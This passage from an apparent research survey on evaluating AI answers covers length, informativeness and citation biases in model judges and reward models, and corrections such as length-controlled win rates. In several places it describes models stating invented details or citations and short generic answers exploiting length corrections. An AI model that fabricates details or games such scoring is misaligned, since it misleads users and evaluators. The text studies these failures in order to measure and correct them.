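*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that model judges, like people, preferred answers with diverse citations, but more strongly. For four of the judges, more diverse citations were associated with a win rate 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points higher. The judges could not look up the cited works, so they could not have known whether those works supported the answer. Citation diversity had a small effect compared with the answer's other content.

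### Informative answers that the image contradicts

When a question is about a picture, an evaluator can check whether the judge uses the evidence in it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user shows a photograph of a park bench and asks for the park's name. One answer correctly explains that the picture doesn't show the name, while the other invents a name and claims that it is on the bench. The model judge chose the invented name, although the same model answered correctly that the picture didn't show one when it was asked the question directly.

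The researchers call this informativeness bias. They had GPT-4o decide which of two answers was more informative without seeing the image, then divided the pairs into those where people preferred the more informative answer and those where they preferred the less informative one. The bias is the difference in the judge's accuracy:

$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{more informative answer preferred}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{less informative answer preferred}}$$

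On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the first kind of pair and 26.3% of the second, a bias of 59 points. Difficulty alone can't explain the 26.3%, because guessing would give 50%. The problem is hard to see in GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 66.5%, because only 32% of the pairs were of the second kind. Removing the image lowered its accuracy by only one point.

GPT-4o both labelled the answers and judged them, which probably exaggerates its bias. But with the same labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 40.6 points and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B had one of 52.9. Length doesn't explain the whole effect, because GPT-4o's bias was still 44.6 points when the two answers had similar lengths.

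Zou and colleagues first tried having the judge answer the question itself and use that answer as a reference. This slightly lowered overall accuracy. It helped when the less informative answer was better, but hurt in the other cases because the judge rejected correct details that its own answer had left out.

Their better method, BIRCH, has the judge correct both candidate answers against the image and merge them into one reference, so that every detail in either candidate has a checked counterpart. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose to 75.8%. Its accuracy on the second kind of pair rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still worse than guessing. In a timing test on a smaller model, the method took about twice as long as ordinary judging.

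### Both errors in one judge

A simple scoring rule can reward both vagueness and detail. For example, a judge might give one point for each topic an answer mentions and two points for citing a study.

| Answer | Topics mentioned | Points for a study | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (ingredients, recipe, timing, practice) | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3 (time, temperature, fingertip test) | 0 | 3 |
| D | 3 (the same as B) | 2 | 5 |

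The judge ranks D first and B last. It can apply both parts of the rule without any knowledge of bread and without looking anything up.

Real judges may behave somewhat like this. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists attributes of answers that predict a judge's preferences. The judge preferred the broader answer 64.7% of the time and the more specific answer 64.1% of the time. Neither preference is necessarily a mistake, since a good answer can be both broad and specific. A direct test would give one judge answers like A, B and D and count how often it ranked B first.

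### Why a vaguer claim is more likely to be true

If one claim implies another, it can't be more probable than the claim it implies:

$$a \Rightarrow b \quad\text{means that}\quad P(a) \le P(b)$$

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) explains this with possible worlds. A vaguer claim is true in more of the ways the world could be. "Proof for four hours" is right for fewer kitchens than "proof for less than nine hours", and "keep an eye on your timing" is right for nearly all of them. A judge that only looks for errors therefore has no reason to prefer B to A. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models may have learned to favour vague answers because people find fewer errors in them to penalise.

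A single overconfident detail can also make a true statement false. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, but the first such pictures dated from nearly two decades earlier. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, point out that the sentence would have been true if Bard had written only that the telescope had taken pictures of such a planet.

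Accuracy alone is a poor measure of an answer, because a vaguer answer can be more accurate but less useful. Ellinger and Groh (2026) found this in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, using questions about when famous people were born and died. LFM2.5-1.2B, a small model, was right 13.8% of the time. When the researchers shortened its dates to just the century, its accuracy rose to 87.1%. But someone who asks for Einstein's date of birth learns little from "the nineteenth century".

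Ellinger and Groh therefore give more credit for narrower dates. If an answer covers $w$ years, it earns the following when correct:

$$G = \frac{\log(1000/w)}{\log(1000 \times 365)}$$

A range of 1,000 years earns 0 and an exact day earns 1. A wrong answer costs 1, and no answer scores 0.

| Correct answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Century | 0.18 |
| Decade | 0.36 |
| Year | 0.54 |
| Exact day | 1 |

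Suppose a model is certain of the year but has probability $p$ of getting the day right. Giving the exact date scores $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, while giving only the year scores 0.54. The exact date therefore scores higher on average only if $p$ is above 0.77. By this measure, LFM's century-level answers averaged 0.03, hardly better than not answering.

The penalty of 1 is arbitrary. A wrong dose of medicine could kill someone, so it should carry a larger penalty than a wrong proofing time, which ruins a loaf of bread. With a larger penalty, the vaguer answer is more often the better choice.

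Even a rule that values detail can favour generic answers if it puts avoiding errors first. In another test, Ellinger and Groh ranked any correct answer above no answer and any wrong answer below it, and preferred the more detailed answer when both were correct. They then compared the models with generic replies such as "an author". The generic replies won more often than they lost against every model, both before and after training, because they were never wrong and the models often were.

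### Retreating to a claim that is still useful

A model that is unsure of a detail can give a less specific answer instead of guessing or refusing to answer. Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, accepted correct answers at several levels of detail and found that models tended to give specific answers that were often wrong. Sampling several answers and combining them into one that was only as specific as the samples supported raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average.

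Jiang, Liu and Van Durme use sampled answers to decide how general a model's claim should be. In their example, a model asked when Brexit happened answers 2020 most often, but sometimes 2019 or 2016. The method starts with 2020, adds the closest alternative, 2019, and has a language model write a claim that covers both. It continues until the claim covers a large enough share of the samples. They choose that share using questions with known answers, so that the error rate stays below a set limit with high probability. A model with seven billion parameters adjusted this way was more accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions. But their scoring did not penalise general answers, so the result doesn't show that its answers were more useful.

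The methods so far get vaguer answers by sampling or by cutting every answer back to a fixed level of detail. Ellinger and Groh instead trained models to choose the level. They sampled 20 answers to each question about a date or place, found the most detailed value that at least 16 of the answers supported, and trained the model to give that value. For dates, Ministral 3 3B scored 0.30 on their measure after this training, compared with 0.15 when they cut all its dates back to the year. Gemma 4 31B, the largest model they tested, scored higher with the simple cut (0.30) than with the training (0.16).

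Longer answers contain many claims, and a model's confidence may be high for some and low for others. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) gives the example of a draft that states where and when the parties signed an agreement. The evidence supports Geneva but not the year, so the program keeps only the place. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trained a model to include as many facts as it could at a required level of accuracy. The model included slightly more facts than one given the same instruction without this training.

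Goren and colleagues measure how much information each claim retains. If $|E|$ is the number of things of the relevant type and $|E_c|$ is the number that fit claim $c$, the information is

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log|E_c|}{\log|E|}$$

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" is true of fewer people, so it gets a higher specificity score (0.39) than "born in England" (0.28). The score does not depend on accuracy, so "born in London" scores 0.39 even for someone born in Paris.

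The program splits an answer into claims and prompts the model to rate its confidence in each. It replaces each doubtful claim with the most specific version that meets a confidence threshold. This left fewer errors than deleting the doubtful claims when both methods kept the same amount of information.

Whether revision leaves readers better off depends on how many errors the original answer had. GPT-5.6 Sol compared 100 pairs of original and revised answers and could consult up to two web sources per pair. It preferred the revised answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. For the 20 answers by gpt-oss-120b, the revised version won 18 times and never lost. For the 20 by GPT-5.2, it won three times and lost 12, mainly because both versions were about equally correct and the original contained more. A human reader agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 25 of the 30 pairs they both judged.

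A high confidence threshold can also make the text absurdly vague. When someone asked about a disagreement with a friend, the most cautious version answered that the friend "might be experiencing something or be in a particular state", which is about as safe and as useless as answer A.

### Checking each detail against evidence

A judge can distinguish B from D only by finding out whether the study exists. Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *SCORE*, describe a way to check details claim by claim, which they built for questions about natural hazards and infrastructure. A language model splits the answer into claims and picks out any mention of a hazard, location, timeline or intensity. Three evaluators (also language models) then compare these details with research abstracts and label each one:

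- "yes" if the abstracts support it
- "no" if they don't support it or contradict it
- "n/a" if the claim contains no detail of that kind

The majority label counts. For each kind of detail $j$, the program calculates $\bar{s}_j$, the share of "yes" labels among the claims not marked "n/a", and then takes a weighted average:

$$\text{SCORE specificity} = \frac{\sum_j \alpha_j \bar{s}_j}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

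The weights $\alpha_j$ are 0.6 for hazard, 0.2 for location and 0.1 each for timeline and intensity. The sums leave out any kind of detail that the answer never mentions. An invented answer might get these labels:

| Claim | Hazard | Location | Timeline | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfires damage power lines in San Diego. | yes | yes | n/a | n/a |
| Wildfires will do more damage within 30 years. | yes | n/a | no | n/a |

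Its score is (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0)/0.9, or 0.89. Removing the unsupported "within 30 years" raises the score to 1, as it should. But "Wildfires can damage power lines" also scores 1, because the program ignores whatever an answer leaves out. Despite its name, the score measures how well the evidence supports the details in an answer, so a very general answer can get full marks. Evaluators should therefore also report the number of supported details.

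Counting the details would work for the baker's answers. If a baking manual confirms that nine hours is too long at 27 °C, that four hours is a sensible target and that the fingertip test works, then answer B has three supported details. D has the same three plus an unsupported study, and A has none because its advice is too general to count.

If each supported detail earns a point and each unsupported one loses a point, B scores 3 and A scores 0. D scores 2 if the study counts as one detail, but 0 if its date, sample size and percentage count separately. B comes first either way, but whether D beats A or ties with it depends on how the evaluator divides up the claims.

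This kind of checking takes a lot of work. Shomee and colleagues needed a collection of about 600,000 climate-related records, and three evaluators had to check every claim. If the collection has nothing on a topic, a true detail about it will look unsupported. The method also tests only whether the abstracts support a detail, and the abstracts can be wrong.

People don't always agree about support either. Pairs of annotators gave the same label 92% of the time for hazards but only 52% of the time for timelines, with a kappa of 0.26. One answer predicted effects over the "next 30–50 years", but the sources discussed the timing of effects without giving that range. The human annotators marked the timeline as supported because the answer gave one. GPT-4o marked it "n/a" because it was vague, and Qwen3-8B, another evaluator, marked it "no" because the sources didn't contain it. Qwen3-8B's label,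 the strictest, seems right because a reader might plan around those years.

Model judges may accept claims too easily even when they have the evidence to check them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study in which judges that check citations accepted claims that the cited passage did not support. The paper also scores judges on the reasons they give, because a judge can easily flag a problem for the wrong reason. An evaluator could similarly have the judge quote the supporting passage and have a person check a sample.

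Someone who can't check every detail could start with those a reader would act on and those that make the answer seem authoritative. In D, these are the four hours and the study.

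## Separating length from substance

Length bias is hard to remove because useful detail also takes words. A judge that tends to prefer longer answers may be rewarding padding, or it may be rewarding the additional substance that longer answers usually contain.

Preference data doesn't show whether longer answers are preferred for their length or their content. Hu, Song and colleagues (*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, 2024) examined 14 public preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. They also had ten reward models score concise, ordinary and detailed answers by GPT-4. The average scores were 1.2, 3.2 and 4.1 respectively, and all ten models scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. But the detailed answers also had more content, so the reward models may have been right to score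 them higher.

### Three tests on answers B and C

To find out whether a judge rewards length or content, an evaluator has to vary them separately. The padding test adds words without adding information, which is how C differs from B. The cutting test removes something the reader needs. For example, cutting B down to its first sentence keeps the cause of the collapse but removes the remedy.

The third test compares answers of equal length. Adding 24 words of advice to B makes it as long as C, at 48 words: "If you need nine hours, put the dough in the fridge after the first two, because cold slows the yeast that makes the gas." The table shows how three kinds of judge would respond.

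| Test | Pair | A sound judge prefers | A judge that always wants more words prefers | A judge that always wants fewer words prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | B (24 words) and C (48) | B, or neither | C | B |
| Cutting | B (24) and its first sentence (12) | B | B | the first sentence |
| Equal length | C (48) and B with the fridge advice (48) | B with the fridge advice | neither | neither |

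A judge that only counts words can pass one of the first two tests, depending on whether it prefers longer or shorter answers, but not both. The equal-length test shows whether a judge recognises content at all, but not what it does when content and length conflict.

The pairs are hard to make well. Padding can add real information, as it did in the sample "verbose" answer from Bharadwaj and colleagues. Cutting can introduce a different flaw. The first 24 words of C end at "27 °C, which", before the diagnosis, and a judge might reject that version only because the sentence is unfinished. It is better to cut at the end of a sentence and to check that the missing part mattered, since some cuts, such as removing "Thank you for the details" from C, would improve the answer.

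### How five judges handled padding and cuts

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran the first two tests on five model judges. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short answers to 50 questions, averaging 64 words, and then expanded them to an average of 178 words without adding new facts. The judges could choose either answer or call a tie. Their score was

$$b = P(\text{prefers the longer answer}) - P(\text{prefers the shorter answer})$$

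so a judge that always chose the longer answer would score +1. For the cutting test, Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut them to about 40% of their length. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the complete answer.

| Judge | Padding, simple prompt | Padding, reasoning and rubric prompt | Cutting, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
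| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

With the simple prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models tended to choose longer answers, GPT-4o showed almost no length bias, and Claude chose shorter answers slightly more often. GPT-4o and Claude also chose the complete answer almost every time, so they weren't just choosing the shorter one.

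The cutting results are less informative about the other three judges. A judge that only counted words would also choose the complete answer every time, which weakens Soumik's argument that these results show the preference for padding isn't only about length. The padding scores are better evidence, because such a judge would score +1 and none of the five scored close to that.

The test used only 50 pairs. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs and GPT-4o's −0.04 is a difference of two, so either could be chance. In 16 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer, so the score is still a valid measure of length preference, but the longer answer in those 16 pairs wasn't the padded one.

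The second prompt instructed the judge to reason step by step and to score each answer for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. It made four of the five judges more favourable to longer answers, perhaps because a longer answer looks more complete. The same prompt, run twice with the answers in both orders, also raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% on a standard set of comparisons. A prompt can therefore make a judge more accurate overall while increasing its bias toward padded answers, so anyone who changes a judge's prompt should repeat the padding test.

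Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of the judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76 for preferring headings, lists and bold type over plain prose with the same content, while two human readers chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. The two answers in a padding test should therefore have the same format.

Soumik collected these results between April and June 2025, so they don't cover the latest judges. The tests take few enough resources that evaluators can repeat them on any new judge.

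### Taking length out of a win rate

If a judge has a length bias, an evaluator can try to correct its verdicts afterwards. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) presents a well-known early correction. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a model judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the average probability the judge assigns to the model's answer being better.

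In a 2024 study that used GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge, researchers could easily manipulate the win rate by changing how much detail they asked for. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3% when it was told to answer in as much detail as possible and 22.9% when it was told to be concise.

Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the model wins is

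$$\text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, turns any number into a probability. The first term reflects how good the model is overall, and the last accounts for instructions that are harder for some models than for others. In the middle term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them. The tanh function levels off, so once the difference in length is large, increasing it further has little effect.

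The researchers calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all instructions. Suppose a model writes like C and the baseline writes like B. On one instruction, the model and instruction terms add to −0.4, the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, and $\phi$ is 1. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76.

| | Sum of terms | Predicted win probability |
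|---|---|---|
| With the length term | −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36 | 59% |
| Length term set to zero | −0.4 | 40% |

The padded style would appear to win until the correction removed the credit for length.

On the real data, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena (the earlier name of LMArena) from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Some models moved far in AlpacaEval's ranking. One version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged only 1,140 characters, rose 20 places.

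The correction can also reward bad short answers. The researchers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, which is appropriate for mostly useless text, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Because the bad answers were also the short ones, the regression attributed their losses to length and corrected for them. The researchers added a weak constraint on $\phi$, which lowered the rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A model that gave short generic replies like A to hard questions could benefit in the same way.

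An alternative correction was worse in this respect. It averages the win rate for answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate for shorter answers, and the same trick raised that average by 40.8 points.

Smaller changes in length also affect the corrected rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 8B that could write to a requested length. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on the length requested. The researchers argue that many questions have no well-defined expected length, and that evaluators should state the length they want.

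### Information mass and answers of matched length

Hu and colleagues object that length mostly affects a win rate through the information an answer contains, so removing the effect of length removes some legitimate credit as well. They split the quality of an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ into two parts:

$$Q(z\mid x)\propto D(z\mid x)+H(z\mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, the probability that a judge would accept the answer regardless of its length. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and tone. $H$ is information mass, measured as conditional entropy, which is roughly the amount of information in the answer that the instruction doesn't already determine.

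The researchers tested each part by giving GPT-4 different instructions and comparing the results with its ordinary answers. Repeating an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers padded with broad, unrelated material also lost to ordinary answers with about the same information mass. When the researchers changed only how much detail they asked for, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones.

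By this account, C has about the same information mass as B and is slightly less desirable, so B should win. D is harder to judge because its invented study adds information mass, and its desirability falls only if the judge realises that the study doesn't exist. Entropy can't show whether information is true or whether the baker needs it.

Making answers longer helped only up to a point. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers in five length ranges and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

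| Average words | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 67.0% |

Information mass kept rising with length, but the longest answers did worse than the second longest. The researchers suggest that very long answers become less consistent. The drop is evidence that the judge does not simply prefer longer answers.

Their own correction, AdapAlpaca, uses these five sets as reference answers and compares each answer with a reference in the same 200-word range, rather than adjusting the verdicts. They checked it against the judgments of 25 technology workers who knew language models well. For GPT-4's concise, detailed and enhanced answers (the enhanced prompt also asked for relevance and logic), the judge's win rates were within about one percentage point of people's.

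Hu and colleagues also use the human judgments to criticise the length-controlled win rate. People gave GPT-4's concise answers a win rate of 10.8% against its ordinary ones, while the length-controlled rate was 35.2%. But people compared the answers at their actual lengths, while Dubois and colleagues' length-controlled rate is meant to estimate the result if the lengths were equal. A fairer check is to compare that rate with people's choices when the reference was of similar length.

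| Answers | People, ordinary reference | Length-controlled rate | People, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 25.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2% | 31.0% | 8.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5% | 38.5% | 40.0% |

For detailed answers, the length-controlled rate is within four points of the matched human figure, so it doesn't seem to lower the scores of ordinary detailed answers much. It is less accurate for enhanced answers, where it is nine or ten points too low for GPT-4 and Llama. Its errors are larger for concise answers from Llama and Qwen, where it is 18 and 22 points too high.

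Even those gaps may be partly due to the matching, because short answers need much narrower ranges than AdapAlpaca uses. Its lowest range runs from 0 to 200 words, and the references in that range average 146. B has 24 words, so AdapAlpaca would match it with a reference about six times as long.

Another weakness of length matching is that it removes any penalty for excess length. C would be compared with other answers of about 48 words and would do well if those were padded too, even though a user would rather read B. Matching helps show which model says more in a given number of words, but an evaluator who also cares about concision has to measure it separately.

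The method can help check whether a change to a model improved its answers or only lengthened them. Hu and colleagues compared versions of TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after training on people's preferences. The training lengthened the largest model's answers from 184 to 267 words. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points against the ordinary references and by 7.0 points against references matched for length, so most of the improvement probably did not come from length.

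### Correcting a reward model's scores after training

A reward model gives each answer a score of its own, so an evaluator can correct the scores directly. The simplest way is to subtract a fixed amount for every character. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, propose subtracting the average score of answers of similar length instead. If $r(x)$ is the score of answer $x$ and $\bar r(\ell)$ is the average score of answers about $\ell$ characters long, the corrected difference between two answers is

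$$\big[r(x_1)-\bar r(\ell_1)\big]-\big[r(x_2)-\bar r(\ell_2)\big]$$

The better of two versions uses locally weighted regression to estimate $\bar r$, giving more weight to answers closest in length. The method needs no new training or human labels, and it processes 300,000 scored answers in about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor.

It assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length, on average. The invented scores below show what happens when that is wrong.

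| Answer | Words | Score | Average score at that length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence of B | 12 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | 24 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 48 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The correction ranks B above C, so the reward model now passes the padding test. But it also ranks the first sentence of B above all of B, so the model fails the cutting test, which it passed before. If 24-word answers score higher than 12-word ones because they tend to include a remedy, subtracting the average takes away credit for the remedy. Huang and colleagues allow for this by letting the user subtract only part of the estimated bias, but someone still has to decide how much. The evaluator could use a set of cut answers to decide, reducing the correction until the complete answers score higher than the cut ones again.

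In their tests, the method raised the accuracy of 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners, by an average of 3.1 points. The largest gain was 9.2 points, and the worst result was a loss of about one point. The average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

The fixed penalty of 0.001 per character also improved results by 2.2 points on average, but it left a correlation of 0.21, partly because it made some reward models favour short answers. The same penalty hardly changed how one reward model, which scored on a different scale, ranked language models.

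Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to train language models. With one reward model, Llama 3 8B's answers averaged 2,404 characters after training on the original scores and 1,867 after training on the corrected ones. Its length-controlled win rate was 51.4% with the correction and 41.8% without it. That measure somewhat favours shorter answers, but the average on eight other benchmarks was also slightly higher with the correction, at 61.9 compared with 60.5.

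A length correction that works on one set of answers can fail on another. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested a different length correction on data unlike the data used to develop it, and for one Llama-based reward model, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44. Evaluators should therefore measure length bias again after the correction, on the kind of answers the model will score.

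### When the question calls for a longer answer

All of these corrections treat length the same way for every question. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a mistake because people want more detail for some questions than for others. For example, they say that a question about what gives garlic its spice needs a short answer, while the request "Explain to me like I'm five" needs a longer one. However, many people would want that explanation to be short too.

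Their reward model gives each answer two scores, one for quality and one for length, and learns from the question how much the length should count:

$$\text{reward} = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, $q$ is the quality score, $\ell$ is the length score and $w$ is the weight. Training includes a penalty for quality scores that track length. The weight $w$ should be small for the baker's question, because a diagnosis and a new proofing time fit in two sentences, and larger for a request to explain every stage of making sourdough.

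The researchers compared their model with an uncorrected one and with two earlier corrections that treat every question alike.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Failures, length-neutral data | Failures, length-sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced training data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| Separate length score, discarded | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Weight depends on the question | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

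The uniform corrections more than doubled the failures on length-sensitive data, which made the reward models less accurate overall. This is the clearest evidence here that removing a length bias can penalize useful detail. The adaptive model avoided much of that damage, but it was only one point more accurate than the uncorrected model.

Bu and colleagues assigned the labels in the table by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, not by asking people how much detail each question needed. A pair could therefore count as length-sensitive just because the preferred answer happened to be longer. Any model that stops favouring length will lose accuracy on such pairs, regardless of how much detail the question needed. A stronger test would have people state how long an answer should be before they see any answers.

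Data from forums about academia, cooking, baking and law provide some independent support for the idea. The link between people's ratings and length varied from forum to forum, and the adaptive model's reliance on length followed that variation more closely than the other models' did.

The researchers also trained language models with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those from uncorrected training. The adaptive version won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, and its answers averaged 228 words, compared with 261 for uncorrected training. The version trained with balanced data won 25% and lost 45%, and its answers averaged only 125 words. GPT-4o may itself favor longer answers, but that wouldn't explain why it preferred the adaptive version's shorter answers to the uncorrected ones.

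### Length adjustments in 2026

Some recent medical benchmarks adjust for length because they score answers against checklists, and a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion. HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, contains 525 conversations that doctors wrote while testing an assistant for clinicians. Its adjustment leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a medical model, gives scores with and without the adjustment, and some models rank differently between the two. Reporting both is good practice because it shows readers how much a ranking depends on length.

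A fixed neutral length gives developers a target. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a commercial medical system whose target on this benchmark is 2,000 to 3,000 characters per answer, with a limit of 4,000. Its answers under 2,000 characters scored worst, possibly because they left out things a clinician needed. But the system also returns a short error message when its underlying model produces nothing, and these messages would also lower the average score for short answers.

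*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets the neutral length at the median length of ten models' answers, which was 1,151 characters for its 852 standardised cases. Longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them. An answer with a safety-critical error always scores zero, however short it is.

A harmless but useless answer can gain from the length adjustment. If a model replies to one of these cases with the medical equivalent of answer A, in under 200 characters, the answer meets none of the criteria and makes no dangerous error, so its score starts at zero and the adjustment raises it. Giving the bonus only to answers that meet some minimum of the criteria would prevent this. The neutral length also depends on which models take part, so adding several long-winded ones would make the other models' answers count as shorter.

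Two training methods suggest other safeguards. *ERR+* (2026) compares each answer's length with the average for other answers to the same question, because harder questions need longer answers. It rewards shorter answers only if they are correct. The five answers to the baker average 34.6 words. B would get a bonus, and C and D would lose points. A, at 32 words, would get a small bonus if the marker counted it as correct, so the rule depends on accurate marking. That is less of a problem for the reasoning tasks the method was built for than for advice.

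*Read Before You Use* (2026) bases its penalty on the length of a reference answer. If the model's answer has $L$ words and the reference has $G$, the penalty is

$$-\frac{1}{2}\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\,L-2G)}{2G}\Big)$$

With B as the reference, $G$ is 24. C has exactly twice as many words, so it loses nothing. An answer of 72 words would lose 0.25, and one of 96 words or more would lose 0.5. The allowance protects useful detail but also permits padding as mild as C's. Short answers such as A get no bonus. This is the safest of the 2026 adjustments for stopping rambling without encouraging generic replies, but it needs a good reference answer for every question.

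### Diversity measures and short texts

Most diversity measures favour short texts, a problem that *Diverse, not Short* (2025) tries to correct. For example, the simplest measure, the type-token ratio, is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. It tends to fall as a text gets longer because common words recur.

| Text | Different words | Total words | Type-token ratio |
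|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence of B | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
| B | 23 | 24 | 0.96 |
| C | 41 | 48 | 0.85 |

The ratio happens to rank B above C, but it ranks the version without a remedy highest. A developer who selected training examples by this ratio could end up with a model that writes less, and mistake its shorter answers for more varied writing.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. The paper warns that a measure called DSI may give longer creative stories high scores mainly because of their length. An evaluator therefore can't correct for length by subtracting the same penalty from every measure.

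To account for length, the paper ranks each text against others of the same length. The researchers collect many texts, group them by length and score them on several standard measures of variety, including the type-token ratio. For each measure, they divide the scores in each group into ten equal parts, or deciles. A new text gets the number of the decile its score falls into, so a 500-word story in the top decile is more varied than about 90% of other 500-word stories.

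The ranking needs enough comparison texts at every length, preferably of the same kind, since a recipe repeats "the dough" more than a poem would. It also can't show whether a text is long enough for its purpose. It would compare B's first sentence only with other 12-word texts, and the sentence could rank high even though the baker still wouldn't know how long to proof the dough.
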